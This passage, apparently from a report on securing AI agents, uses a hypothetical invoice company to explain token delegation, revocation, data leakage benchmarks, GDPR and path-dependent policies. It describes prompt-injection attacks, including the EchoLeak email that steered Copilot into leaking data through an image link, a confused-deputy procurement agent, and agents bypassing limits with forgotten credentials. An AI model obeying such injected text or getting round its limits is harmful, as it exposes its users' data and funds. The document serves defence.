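2. The orchestrator proves its own identity to the authorisation server, presents evidence of the clerk's login, and requests access to Harlow Paper's payments and deliveries.
3. The server compares the request with the clerk's rights, the orchestrator's rights and the company's policy. It then issues a token or refuses.
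4. The orchestrator assigns the queue lookup to the payment agent. It presents its token to the server and requests a narrower one for that agent. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, defines this step.
5. The payment agent presents the new token to the payment queue. Software in front of the queue checks that the token is genuine, current and sufficient for the request.
6. The token expires, and any later request needs a new one.

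The two tokens might contain the following, with illustrative expiry times:

| Field | Orchestrator's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk | The clerk |
| Agent acting for the user | Orchestrator | Payment agent |
| Systems that accept it | Payment queue and ledger | Payment queue |
| Permission | Read Harlow Paper's payments and deliveries | Read Harlow Paper's payments |
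| Lifetime | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

The separate fields for user and agent distinguish delegation from impersonation. An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as "read payments", which is too coarse to limit access to one supplier's payments. NIST mentions a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions.

Token exchange can add rights unless the company configures the server to refuse such exchanges. The standard also lets a token list the agents that handled the task earlier, but only for information. The receiving system bases its decision on the user and the current agent, so a privileged agent would still be given access if a less trustworthy one had passed it the task. The orchestrator must hold every right it hands out, which makes it the most valuable agent to attack.

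Two other token formats, Biscuits and Macaroons, let an agent make a narrower copy of its token without contacting the server. The OpenID Foundation considers them better suited to decentralised networks of agents, while exchanging tokens through a central server adds a delay but makes revocation simpler. The invoice company has little reason to avoid the delay. If each of the three sub-agents needs one token per invoice, the server handles 6,000 exchanges a day, or about one every five seconds over eight hours.

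### Ending access in the middle of a task

Short token lifetimes limit the damage if a token is stolen, but some tasks outlast them. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. Such an agent needs a lasting identity and must obtain fresh tokens as it works. Each renewal should include a check that the person who authorised the task still has the right to authorise it.

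The foundation calls revocation, which means cancelling access before it expires, largely unsolved. A system that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires. If agents have made copies with narrower permissions and passed them on, there is no clear way to cancel the copies at once.

Suppose the invoice company queues its 2,000 payments evenly over eight hours, or 250 an hour. If someone revokes the payment agent's access while its token has an hour left, the agent could queue another 250 payments. With five minutes left, it could queue about 21. The foundation also suggests limiting the number of operations each token permits. A token valid for one payment would allow at most one, however long the revocation took to reach the queue. The foundation's Shared Signals Framework can tell other systems about a revocation in near real time, if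 they support it.

Revoking an agent's access can also leave work half done. The payment agent writes the invoice entry, updates the supplier's balance and then queues the payment. If it loses access just after updating the balance, the invoice may appear paid although no payment has been queued. Whoever revokes access therefore needs a list of the invoices in progress, so that a clerk can finish or undo the work on each one.

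Even after a company cancels a compromised agent's tokens, the agent may remain registered and other systems may still trust it. Removing it fully means deleting its identity, notifying connected systems, taking it off their access lists and transferring anything it owns.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A client in the agent's software connects to an MCP server, which offers tools such as a search of the contract store. South notes that MCP's original design had no authentication and that its developers added it after user feedback. The developers chose OAuth 2.1.

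Authorisation is optional in a draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation rules that predates the latest version. Under that draft, web connections that use authorisation should follow the OAuth procedure, while programs that communicate locally take credentials from their environment. In November 2025 the protocol added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few permissions and request more as it needs them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Descope (2025), a company that sells login software, says in an updated post that the most significant revision came on 28 July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) stresses that authorisation under the protocol may involve several systems and organisations. Before buying an MCP product, the invoice company should ask which version it follows and whether authorisation is switched on.

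At the time of the OpenID paper, these rules covered only the connection between client and server. The server must then log in to the ledger or another system itself, often by a custom method. If it uses one powerful service account, every request reaches the ledger under the same identity, and the limits on the agents' tokens have no effect there. The server has to apply those limits itself or pass on a suitable token.

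### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use their procurement scenario to explain the confused deputy. To reduce friction, the organisation gives its procurement agent broad access and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and accept its actions without question. An attacker who takes over one of its minor tools can't approve payments directly but can send carefully worded requests to the procurement agent, which can. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

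The financial system receives a request from the procurement agent, confirms that the agent may approve payments, and accepts it. The system makes no technical error, but it wrongly treats the agent's rights as proof that the request is legitimate, when the request originated with someone who had no such rights.

Checking permission only at start-up makes the attack easier, because the system keeps using an approval after circumstances change. The agencies describe a customer support agent whose operators give an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on stored approvals, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a check for each request. Because the agent is poorly separated from other agents, the attacker can then reach billing and refunds.

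Narrower delegation would limit the attacker in the procurement scenario. If the agent had held only a token for emailing one vendor about a delivery date, the compromised tool might have caused a misleading email but could not have triggered a payment. Checking each action would also let the organisation block the agent as soon as someone detected the compromise. The agencies recommend checking every request through a central service and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges and require any delegation by an agent to have approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

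Another of their examples shows why the requester's rights matter. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. Under the overlap rule, the system would refuse the deletion because the insider had no right to request it.

These checks can't stop agents from causing harm through actions they are permitted to take. For example, one agent could hand Harlow Paper's prices to another, which then puts them in the reference line of a payment to a rival. Catching this requires rules that take earlier steps into account.

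### What existing standards cover

The OpenID Foundation concludes that existing standards work well when a user is present and one agent uses several tools within a trust domain (systems under one authority, such as a single company). Most of the invoice workflow stays within such a domain, but the bank is outside it. For bank transfers, the foundation points to FAPI, its stricter security profile for OAuth, which ties each token to the software that received it. The invoice company gives none of its agents such a token, because a person releases the queued transfers.

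Apart from revocation and answers for mixed audiences, the paper identifies several gaps:

- An agent may need approval hours after the user has left. A standard called CIBA can send a request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work, but it does nothing to reduce the number of requests.
- When agents from different companies work together, each company needs a way to verify authority that another company granted. Draft standards would carry the original user's identity across the boundary, but every participant has to support and trust them.
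- Microsoft, Okta and others sell identity systems for agents, but these work together only to a limited extent, so an agent could end up with a separate identity in each.

Reid and colleagues also say that controls depend on infrastructure that is missing, including agent identity standards. The OpenID paper relies on specialists' judgement and hypothetical cases, and does not measure how often any of these gaps causes harm. It dates from October 2025, before the latest MCP revision, so its account of that protocol is partly out of date. Delegating across organisations is a more fundamental difficulty, because no single company can impose a solution.

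### The NIST project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products for other organisations to copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project for agents in February. The project would use existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to identify agents, authorise them, link them to users, log their actions and track where their data came from. The suggested settings were office work, security operations and software development inside an organisation. The first phase would leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The main product would be a practice guide describing a working example in detail.

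In the proposal, Booth and colleagues also asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to decide whether the user may see the result. The invoice company can largely avoid the first difficulty because its workflow has a fixed order, but a company using a general office assistant can't.

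The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's post discusses shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under local user accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. These topics come partly from the comments and partly from other conversations, and the post doesn't give the number of respondents who raised each one. Its main argument is that most of these problems are decades old and that agents make them worse.

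The project is at an early stage. The NCCoE's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), lists its status as soliciting comments. The centre has published a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The programme entry for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November 2026 still refers to the demonstration project as a planned one. For now, companies have to assemble their own designs from the standards and vendors' products.

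### The cost of narrow permissions

Fine-grained permissions take a lot of work to maintain. If the invoice company listed rights separately for four agents, ten actions and 1,500 suppliers, it would have 60,000 entries to keep up to date. A general rule, such as "the matching agent may read the record of the supplier on the current invoice", can replace thousands of them. But general rules depend on accurately labelled records, and many document stores already give people more access than they need. NIST observes that security staff have long struggled to set fine-grained access rights, even for people. South expects manual or fine-grained authorisation to become unworkable as the number of agents and tools grows. Neither source gives figures for the labour required.

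Wrong refusals add up over a long task. Suppose the company's rules mistakenly block 2% of legitimate tool calls, independently of one another. An invoice that needs 12 calls then has a 0.98¹², or 78%, chance of getting through without a refusal. The other 22% amount to about 430 invoices a day, and at three minutes each, a clerk would need more than 21 hours to handle them. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% would reduce the blocked invoices to about 24 a day. The rules therefore have to be very accurate before the agents save much work.

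Staff who face hundreds of refusals will want to widen the agents' access, which is what caused the problem in the procurement scenario. But a person asked to approve every exception may eventually approve one they shouldn't. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. NIST also warns that an agent with strict limits may get around them by exploiting a vulnerability or finding forgotten credentials. Removing old keys from files and logs is therefore as important as setting the limits.

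The company can use its trial with 50 suppliers to find out which rights the agents need. The head of accounts payable would review the refusals, add specific rights where the rules were wrong, and remove rights that the agents never used. If the company can't write detailed rules for everything, it should first write them for access to contracts and prices and for writes to the payment queue. It can use coarser rules for ledger entries because an accountant can reverse them.

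## Access to data held in many systems

Tokens and permission rules protect a record only when the agent requests it from the system that holds it. If the agent instead reads a search index, an exported file or its own notes from an earlier task, the original system cannot deny access. The invoice company therefore has to know both which data its agents may read and how each piece of data reaches them.

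### Four routes to the same contract

Suppose the company gets into a dispute with its supplier Harlow Paper, and at noon the legal department restricts access to the supplier's contract to two lawyers. An agent may still be able to use the contract that afternoon, depending on the route it uses to access it.

A live query goes through a connector to the contract store when the agent needs the file. If the connector passes on the identities of the agent and the requester, the store applies the new restriction and blocks the request. If the connector logs in with its own service account, the store checks only that account's rights, and the agent can still read the contract.

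A search index is a copy made in advance. Indexing software reads every document, splits the text into passages and stores them in a form that can be searched by meaning. When the agent runs a search, its software adds the closest passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The original permissions still apply only if the indexing software also copied the list of people who may read each document and the search filters its results by that list. The list can also be out of date between updates. If someone restricts the contract at noon and the index updates at midnight, the contract remains searchable for twelve hours. An update that looks only for changed documents can also miss a clerk's move to another department, because the move changes the clerk's rights without changing any documents.

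Copied files take on the permissions of the place where they are saved. If someone exported the contract terms to a spreadsheet last year, the legal department's restriction does not apply to the spreadsheet.

Data is hardest to trace when it reaches the agent through its memory. After processing an earlier invoice, the agent may have saved a note that Harlow Paper gives a 12% discount on large orders. The note may not record which contract the figure came from, so it stays in memory even if that contract is restricted or deleted.

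| Route | What checks the request | When the restriction takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live query with the agent's and requester's identities | The contract store | At the next query |
| Live query with a service account | The contract store, but only for that account | When someone restricts the account |
| Search index | The index's copy of the permissions, if it has one | After the next update |
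| Copied file | The folder that holds the copy | When someone finds the copy |
| Memory | The memory store's own rules, if it has any | When someone finds the note |

On every route, the check has to happen before the text enters the model's input. After that, only the model's judgement or an output filter can keep a fact out of the answer.

Many data sources are poorly equipped for this check. In *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations*, Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 69 studies relevant to data in construction and property. They rated nine kinds of source on whether an organisation can enforce permissions when an agent reads the data. They rated six kinds low, including cost databases and asset registers, three moderate (contracts, reports and planning documents), and none high. These ratings are the reviewers' own judgement of common practice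 in one industry, but most companies in other industries also have cost databases and contracts.

### Old sharing settings

Staff often share a folder with the whole company because it is quicker than listing names. The mistake does little harm while nobody knows the folder exists. Suppose the company has 200,000 documents, and ten of them are pay files that managers left open to everyone. An employee who opened 20 documents a day at random would need about 1,000 working days to come across one. An agent that can search everything could find all ten when someone asks, "What do we pay our drivers?"

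The overlap rule from the previous section doesn't prevent this, because the clerk who asks has permission to open the files, the agent has permission to search them, and the task needs them. The permissions were wrong before the company had any agents. The agent only made the error easy to exploit for a curious colleague or someone with a stolen login.

A general office assistant is the most exposed because it usually has access to everything its user can open. The invoice agents are safer because their functions are narrow, except where the intake agent's connector gives it access to the whole contract store.

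### Records that reveal more together

An agent that combines data from several systems can disclose confidential information even when the permissions on each system are correct. For example, an invoice might show that a company has hired a law firm known for takeovers. A calendar might show that the finance director is meeting the owner of Harlow Paper, the company's supplier, and a travel booking might show that a consultant is visiting Harlow's factory. Each record is unremarkable by itself, but together they suggest that the company plans to buy Harlow.

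*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens through an agent's memory. In its introductory example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for counselling at a named clinic. When the user later asks for something harmless, such as a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling although the list doesn't require it.

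The benchmark has 288 invented cases of this type, and automated validators checked that no single session revealed the secret. Six memory systems stored the sessions and retrieved up to five items for the later task. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model instructed not to include private facts that the task didn't need, then wrote the answer. Yang and colleagues counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

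Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% across the memory systems, compared with 22.9% when the model received the whole history and zero when it received none. LangMem had the lowest rate, in large part because it stored less information. All three facts reached the model in only 60% of LangMem's trials. When they did, 13.8% of answers disclosed the secret, about the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, which had the highest overall rate.

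These percentages are a poor guide to company workflows because the cases concern a personal assistant, and the model reliably completed the assigned task in no more than about a fifth of them. The experiment is more useful for understanding how the model comes to reveal secrets. In a separate test on some of the cases, Yang and colleagues removed shared identifiers and other clues linking the sessions. This could change whether the model stated the secret, even though all the sensitive values remained visible. Scanning each record for sensitive words therefore misses secrets that emerge only when records are connected, and nobody can know when saving a record what it will reveal in combination with later ones.

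Disclosures also accumulate over time. An earlier benchmark, CIMemories, gives a model an invented person's profile and a series of tasks, such as applying for a bank loan, and labels which facts are appropriate to share with each recipient. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for frontier models on this benchmark. *It Takes Two* (2026) used a small model on the same benchmark and found that the share of facts leaked at least once rose to about 26% after 48 tasks. A short trial may therefore greatly understate how much an agent will disclose over months of use.

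### Names, formats and versions

Even an agent with the right permissions can pick the wrong record. The ledger may list "Harlow Paper Ltd" and the supplier record "Harlow Ppr", while the invoice uses a trading name that appears in neither. One system may write 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04/03. The contract store may contain an original agreement, an amendment and an unsigned draft, each with a different price.

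Ersoz and colleagues distinguish between systems that can't read each other's files and systems that define the same data differently. In the studies they reviewed, common formats had largely solved the first problem, but agreement on meaning rarely extended beyond a single application. They also note that connecting an agent through a standard such as MCP doesn't establish which organisation's data it should treat as current and correct.

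Search by meaning can make this worse, because an old contract and its replacement use almost the same words and rank equally well. An agent that has permission to read the original agreement but not the amendment will probably treat the original as current. The system should therefore tell the agent that a newer version exists, even if the agent can't open it.

The invoice company can choose one authoritative source for each fact. Bank details come from the supplier record, prices from the signed contract in force, and quantities from the delivery entry. If two sources disagree, the agent stops and passes the invoice to a clerk. The clerk's workload depends on how untidy the records are. If 2% of the 1,500 suppliers have duplicate records and invoices are spread evenly, those 30 suppliers will cause about 40 stopped invoices a day. At three minutes each, these take a clerk two hours, so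 merging the duplicates soon saves more time than it takes.

### When one agent serves several people

Context leakage occurs when data that an agent handles for one person appears in its work for another. Suppose two clerks who handle different suppliers question the same orchestrator. The first asks about Harlow Paper's prices, which remain in the conversation. The second, who is not allowed to see those prices, asks why paper costs have risen, and the orchestrator includes them in its answer.

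Reid and colleagues give two reasons why agents disclose confidential information. Developers train most language models to talk to a single user, so the models are not good at keeping track of who is allowed to know what. Agents also pass on confidential details when they hand off work in ordinary prose, and the receiving agent can't tell which ones the sender included by mistake. An agent can reveal a secret by being helpful, for example by explaining that a manager can't attend a meeting because of a private commitment.

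Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% on meeting summaries, even with explicit privacy instructions. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 to write 20 meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague mustn't find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting, and the model has to summarise it for everyone there.

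Over ten runs per transcript, GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once in 80% of the meetings. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help, as the leakage rate was still 40%. An older model, InstructGPT, leaked only 9% of the time but left out the public information in 64% of summaries, so a low leakage rate alone does not make a model useful. The researchers searched for exact words, so they could have missed paraphrased secrets. More importantly, Reid and colleagues use the result in 2026 to support a claim about frontier models, but it comes from testing 2023 models on 20 artificial meetings.

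*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Microsoft and a Chinese university, tested newer models on office work. An agent searches one employee's emails, chats and meeting records, then writes to a manager, colleague, subordinate or outsider. Each of the 125 scenarios normally contains four facts that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't see, such as the lowest price the company would accept in a negotiation. The employee is allowed to read all of these facts, so access permissions can't prevent the agent from leaking them.

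| Model and instruction | Cases with at least one sensitive fact disclosed | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to consider sender, recipient and each fact | 22.1% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violation rate by about six percentage points but made its messages less complete. The rate nearly doubled when the user listed relevant sources without filtering them, as busy staff might do. Messages to superiors leaked more often than messages to subordinates. The scenarios are simulated, and GPT-5.2 both generated and judged them, although its judgements agreed with human labels in 83% to 91% of cases.

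In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce tested whether agents would refuse direct requests for confidential data. They filled a test version of the company's customer database with invented records and gave agents two search tools. Simulated users then asked for other customers' details, internal figures or company knowledge such as unpublished pricing. In the version of the test for companies that sell to other businesses, the agents refused between 0% and 2.9% of these requests under the standard instructions.

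When models were explicitly told to decline such requests, their refusal rates rose to between 1.7% and 62.9%, depending on the model and whether the conversation had several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate on single requests rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its success rate on ordinary customer tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on ordinary tasks with the instructions, but it still refused hardly any of the requests. The instructions generally worked less well in longer conversations.

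The near-zero refusal rates in CRMArena-Pro are alarming only if the model is the sole safeguard. The agents could search the whole database, and their standard instructions didn't require them to refuse. If a connector returns only the current customer's records, the agent can't reveal another customer's order, even if it tries to. The problem in CI-Work is harder to solve this way, because its agents had legitimate reasons to read the sensitive material.

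Neither benchmark includes the leading models of late 2026, which may well leak less. But newer or larger models are not necessarily safer. In CI-Work, larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, probably because they found and used more of the material. *GateMem* (2026) tested agent memory shared by several people, including whether agents respect access limits and deletion requests. It found current designs unreliable even when they did well on ordinary tests of recall.

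### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the United Kingdom's version apply to personal data, which is information about identifiable people. This includes a sole trader's bank details and a remark in a supplier's email that someone is in hospital, but not a limited company's price list. Four of the rules directly affect how agents use data.

**Purpose.** An organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The invoice agents can read a sole trader's account number to pay an invoice. Using the trader's payment history to judge whether they are in financial trouble would be a different purpose, which the company would have to justify separately.

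**Minimisation** means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. An agent that loads a supplier's entire correspondence to find one order number is unlikely to meet this requirement. The form-filling agent in Google's Singapore trial had the same problem when it entered personal details that the application didn't need.

An organisation may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. It may need to keep an invoice for years because of tax rules, but those rules don't justify keeping an agent's note that a sole trader asked for early payment because of surgery. Deleting an email from the mailbox doesn't delete any copies in the index, the agent's memory or its traces. Each copy needs its own deletion date or a link to the original so that it is deleted at the same time.

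An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. It must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. For an agent, a useful description would cover all four access routes and what the agent can do with the data. The organisation should repeat the assessment when it adds a connector or turns on memory, since either can change the risk even if the agent's stated job stays the same.

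Open-ended tasks make these rules hard to comply with. If a manager tells an agent to "find ways to save money", the agent decides at runtime which data might help. It could read staff calendars, expense claims and sick leave, all of which have some bearing on costs. The company can't tell people in advance what it will use their data for, and limiting the agent to "necessary" data excludes little when almost anything could be relevant. A broader stated purpose would cover more of the agent's actions, but the law requires the purpose to be specific.

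The company can keep the flexibility by splitting the task. The agent first proposes a question and the sources it would need, such as contracts and invoices to compare paper prices across suppliers. Someone then checks whether the proposal fits the purposes for which the company holds the data and, if it does, gives the agent access to only those sources. If the agent later needs expense claims, it has to ask again. This slows the work and prevents some unexpected discoveries, but without the check the agent would decide what the company's purposes are.

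Regulators are still working out how the rules apply. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, and the French AI and Digital Council published a joint note on agentic AI on 20 July 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the note considers where agents might strain the GDPR and identifies legal and technical measures that could help. It is exploratory and does not set definitive expectations or announce further guidance. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Spanish regulator have also published on the subject. A company that follows such commentary can show that it took the issue seriously, but still has to justify its own design under the general rules.

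### Controls and their costs

The company should clean up permissions first, because live queries and well-built indexes reproduce any permission errors in the source. If 1,200 folders are open to all staff and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 100 hours. Some employees will lose access they relied on, and new mistakes will appear as people keep sharing files. The company can start with folders that hold pay, contracts and bank details, and keep agents out of the others until someone has checked them.

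Leaving data where it is reduces the number of copies to track and lets restrictions take effect at the next query. The invoice agents make 18,000 reads a day, which is fewer than one a second over eight hours, so most business systems should cope. But an agent can't work when the source is down, and older systems often search only by exact words. If the company needs to search contracts by meaning, it can index only those and have the software check the contract store again before passing a result to the model.

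Separate contexts keep one person's data out of another's conversation. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each person, where this is practical. The invoice workflow would start a new context for each of its 2,000 daily invoices, so it would read some records repeatedly and lose useful lessons. The company can keep a harmless lesson, such as "this supplier sends scanned images", in a fixed field of the supplier record instead of in free-form memory. Separation doesn't solve the problem in CI-Work, where one task legitimately needs a source that also contains secrets.

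Placeholders, like the reference codes in Terminal 3's payroll, keep real values away from the model. The payment agent might work with "account 17", and trusted software outside the agent would check whether the agent may use that account before inserting the real number. This suits bank details, which the agent only needs to pass on. The matching agent has to compare prices, so the company would need a separate function that compares two hidden amounts and returns only "match" or "no match". Placeholders can also act as the connecting clues that Yang and colleagues removed. If "employee 42" appears in every system, an agent can still piece together that person's activities, so the codes should change between tasks where the work allows.

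Sensitivity labels, such as "confidential: finance", let software block or restrict whole classes of documents. They depend on staff applying them correctly, and overcautious labels will stop legitimate work. When an agent summarises a labelled file, the summary may also lose the label. The software can give the summary the strictest label found on any of its sources, but after a few handoffs almost everything may be labelled confidential. This rule would still fail in the takeover example, where no single record deserves a label.

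Instructions to the model and filters on its output are useful as a last layer of protection, but neither is sufficient. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were told to hide a secret word while writing something else. One model avoided the word "violin" but described a slender stringed instrument made of glowing wood. A filter that looks for the word would miss this description. Stronger instructions reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

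Training can help more, at least in the laboratory. The training method in *It Takes Two* kept leakage below 5% on the test where the model reached about 26% without it. But further training for other goals can also weaken privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may disclose private details from memory without being asked, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

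The company should therefore include a test for leaks among those it reruns after a model change, using conversations as long as the real ones. It could add an invented supplier with an unusual price to the test data, then look for that price in answers, handoffs and memory. A person should also read a sample of these, because a search for the number won't catch a statement that one supplier charges twice as much as the rest.

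## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

Suppose the invoice company gives the intake agent an email tool so that it can ask suppliers for missing order numbers. The agent is now allowed to read Harlow Paper's contract and to email suppliers. If it reads the contract and then emails a rival paper merchant, the message could include Harlow's prices. Both requests pass the permission checks because each check covers only the current request. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent needs both. The company therefore needs a rule about the order of actions, such as "no email to a supplier after reading another supplier's contract".

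Filtering the email's content is a poor substitute because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, a filter can detect a social security number in an email but can't detect that the agent had just read confidential deal data.

### How prompt injection exploits the gap

An agent can combine two permissions badly by accident, but an outsider can also cause this deliberately through prompt injection. The agent's software joins the company's instructions, the clerk's question and any documents the agent reads into one text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model can't reliably tell which parts of that text have authority. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a user's input as a command.

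EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the data flow in a commercial product. Copilot can read the emails and files its user can open. An outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot reads the email along with the internal data. Its answer then includes an image whose web address contains some of that data. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, without a click, which sends the data out of the company.

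Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

The attack got past all of Copilot's existing defences, including a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove external links and browser rules restricting where content could come from. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends better filters, as well as access rules that depend on where data came from. These access rules would prevent a stranger's email from influencing what Copilot did with internal files, even if the classifier failed to recognise the email as an attack.

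### Three capabilities to keep apart

Willison's rule of thumb is that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so removing any one prevents the theft. EchoLeak involved all three, as Willison (2025) noted when Microsoft released its fix. External communication is easy to overlook because it includes loading an image or displaying a link that a user might click.

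In the original invoice workflow, without the email tool, the rule gives this result:

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Contracts | Suppliers' emails and invoices | None |
| Matching agent | Prices, orders | Only through handoffs | None |
| Payment agent | Payment queue, balances | Only through handoffs | The payment's reference line |

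The intake agent passes the test, but the workflow as a whole has all three capabilities because text from an email can reach the payment agent, which writes reference lines that suppliers read. The company can close this route by having ordinary software write the reference line, using only the invoice number in a fixed format. Giving the intake agent an email tool would open a much wider route.

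The rule of thumb covers only data theft. An injected instruction that makes the payment agent queue the same invoice twice would cost the company money without revealing any secrets. The rule also excludes a lot of useful work, such as answering customers' emails, which requires an agent to read messages from strangers, look up accounts and send replies.

### Why instructions and filters are not enough

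A company that needs all three capabilities can reduce the number of successful attacks by telling the agent to ignore instructions in documents, or by buying a filter that detects them. But telling the agent to ignore them can't block an action, and a filter will miss some attacks.

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each malicious email, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 20 different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance may be higher, because attackers can learn from their failures. Filters are still useful against careless attackers, but a payment system needs a barrier that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

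### Scoring the next step in light of earlier ones

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. Each rule, which they call a policy, takes four inputs: the agent's registered details, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of relevant facts about the organisation's agents. It returns a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always produce the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

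The paper gives eight example policies:

| Policy | Inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | Agent | 1 if its definition differs from the registered version |
| Documentation | Agent | 1 if its purpose, owner or risk class is missing |
| Permitted hours | Agent | 1 outside the hours allowed for its risk class |
| Check before personal data | Path, action | 1 if it would access personal data without an earlier classification step |
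| Approval before external action | Agent, path, action | 1 if a high-risk agent has no recorded approval |
| Data leaving the organisation | Path, action, shared record | Highest sensitivity read so far, divided by the maximum, for an external action; otherwise 0 |
| Information barrier | All four | 1 if the agent has read data from one side and the action involves the other |
| Step limit | Path | Rises evenly to 1 at the maximum number of steps |

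Ordinary access control is a special case of these rules that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Rules such as "no payment within a day of a change of bank details" need the shared record, because a clerk may have made the change and the payment agent's own path would not include it.

A policy engine evaluates the rules before each action. It can let the action proceed, stop the task, or pause it to give the agent a hint, request human approval or alert someone. For most rules, it can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity read, the number of steps and whether anyone has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

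The engine combines the individual scores p₁, p₂ and so on into one score for the step:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − p_j)

Suppose the intake agent has taken 10 of a permitted 40 steps and has read a contract with sensitivity 3 out of 5. It now proposes to email a supplier. The data rule gives 3/5, or 0.6, and the step limit gives 10/40, or 0.25. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. If a third rule gives 0.1, the score rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.73. With a blocking threshold of 0.72, the third rule's low score would be enough to block the email.

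Kaptein and colleagues list the score's growth with the number of policies as an open problem, although they say earlier that the score "does not grow artificially" with that number. The example supports the later statement. The score can never exceed 1, but twenty rules that each give 0.05 produce 0.64, more than the data rule alone gives for the contract.

Some growth is reasonable, because more rules mean more ways to commit a violation. But multiplying the terms is correct only if the violations are independent. If the legal and security departments each write a rule about data leaving the company, and both rules give 0.6 for the same danger, the formula returns 0.84 although the true probability is 0.6. For scores of 0.6 and 0.25, the chance of at least one violation could be from 0.6, if the less likely violation occurs only when the other does, to 0.85, if the two never occur together.

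More fundamentally, the inputs aren't probabilities. A sensitivity grade of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that 60% of such emails would break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation by their affiliated company, Kyvvu, treats scores as indicators of severity. Turning the scores into probabilities would require a large collection of paths that people had marked as violations or not, and no large enough collection exists. Without an experiment, there is no evidence yet on how many violations the method catches or how much legitimate work it stops.

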